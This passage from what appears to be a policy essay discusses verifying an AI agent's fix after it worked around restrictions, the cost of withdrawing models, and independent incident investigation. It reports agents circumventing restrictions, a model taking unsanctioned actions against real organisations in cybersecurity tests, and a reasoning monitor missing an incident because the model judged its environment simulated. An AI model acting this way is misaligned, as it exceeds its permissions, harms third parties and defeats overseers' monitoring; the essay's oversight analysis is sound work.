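The check should count failures per relevant encounter. Suppose an agent used to work around a restriction in 2% of the tasks where it met one, and the developer believes an update has cut this rate by 90%, to 0.2%. By the 3/n rule, the developer needs 1,500 such encounters in real use without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.2%. A popular model might meet 1,500 restrictions in an hour, so its developer can gather enough encounters far sooner than Waymo can with closed freeway lanes. The developer could restore access for a small share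 of customers, check the results and then widen access.

Counting failures is harder, because monitors can miss them. Anthropic found that a monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. People should therefore examine a random sample of the agent's actions, including those from tasks that raised no alarm. If they find even one repeat of a serious failure, the restriction should return automatically, without another review of the overall record.

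### The cost to users

Withdrawing a model can hurt people who did nothing wrong. A security team may lose the tool it uses to find flaws while attackers keep their open-weight models. A hospital may have built its record-keeping around one model and need weeks to test another. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a company's database could also cause damage.

Developers can prepare for this by keeping an earlier approved version available, telling customers in advance which functions they might switch off, and letting tasks already under way reach a safe stopping point unless the danger is immediate. Going back to an earlier version isn't always safer, though. For example, Mythos 5 behaved considerably worse than Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's recreation.

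Customers who can't tolerate an interruption should be able to switch to another model, and developers should give them notice and tools for switching where possible. But developers should still be willing to withdraw a model that customers depend on, because otherwise the most widely used model would be the hardest to stop. A hospital that can't function without a particular model also has a weakness in its own safety plan, since an ordinary outage would disrupt it in the same way.

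If every disclosure led to a full withdrawal, companies would have a strong reason to look less carefully for incidents. Narrow restrictions reduce that incentive, and regulators can reduce it further by treating concealment more harshly than the incident itself.

### Who should investigate?

Anthropic has given METR more access than most companies have given an outsider, but the terms changed from one review to the next. Anthropic could veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In the November review, Anthropic could not veto the highest-level conclusions, but it removed most of the best evidence. For the review of the four break-ins, METR got wide access for an initial eight weeks to transcripts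 and to employees, who could share confidential information.

These arrangements are useful, and Anthropic made them voluntarily. But they depend on the company's consent, and a developer with more to hide could decline.

A government body investigating an incident may not be independent either. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time. The investigation the institute published in October therefore covered its own decision as well as Anthropic's model.

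An investigator modelled on the NTSB, separate from developers, testers and regulators, could have examined the institute's test, Anthropic's break-ins and OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face together. In all three, a model reached real systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Each organisation has now tightened its own tests, but no one was responsible for making every other laboratory check for the same risk.

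The main objections to a body that investigates AI incidents are speed and secrecy. The NTSB took 20 months to finish its report on Uber's crash. If Anthropic kept to the ten-week interval between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, it could release eight more models in that time, so the investigator would have to issue urgent findings within weeks. It would also hold transcripts that could teach someone how to attack real systems, so it would need security as good as the developers' own. It should be able to demand records, interview staff without their managers present, and decide for itself what is too dangerous to publish.
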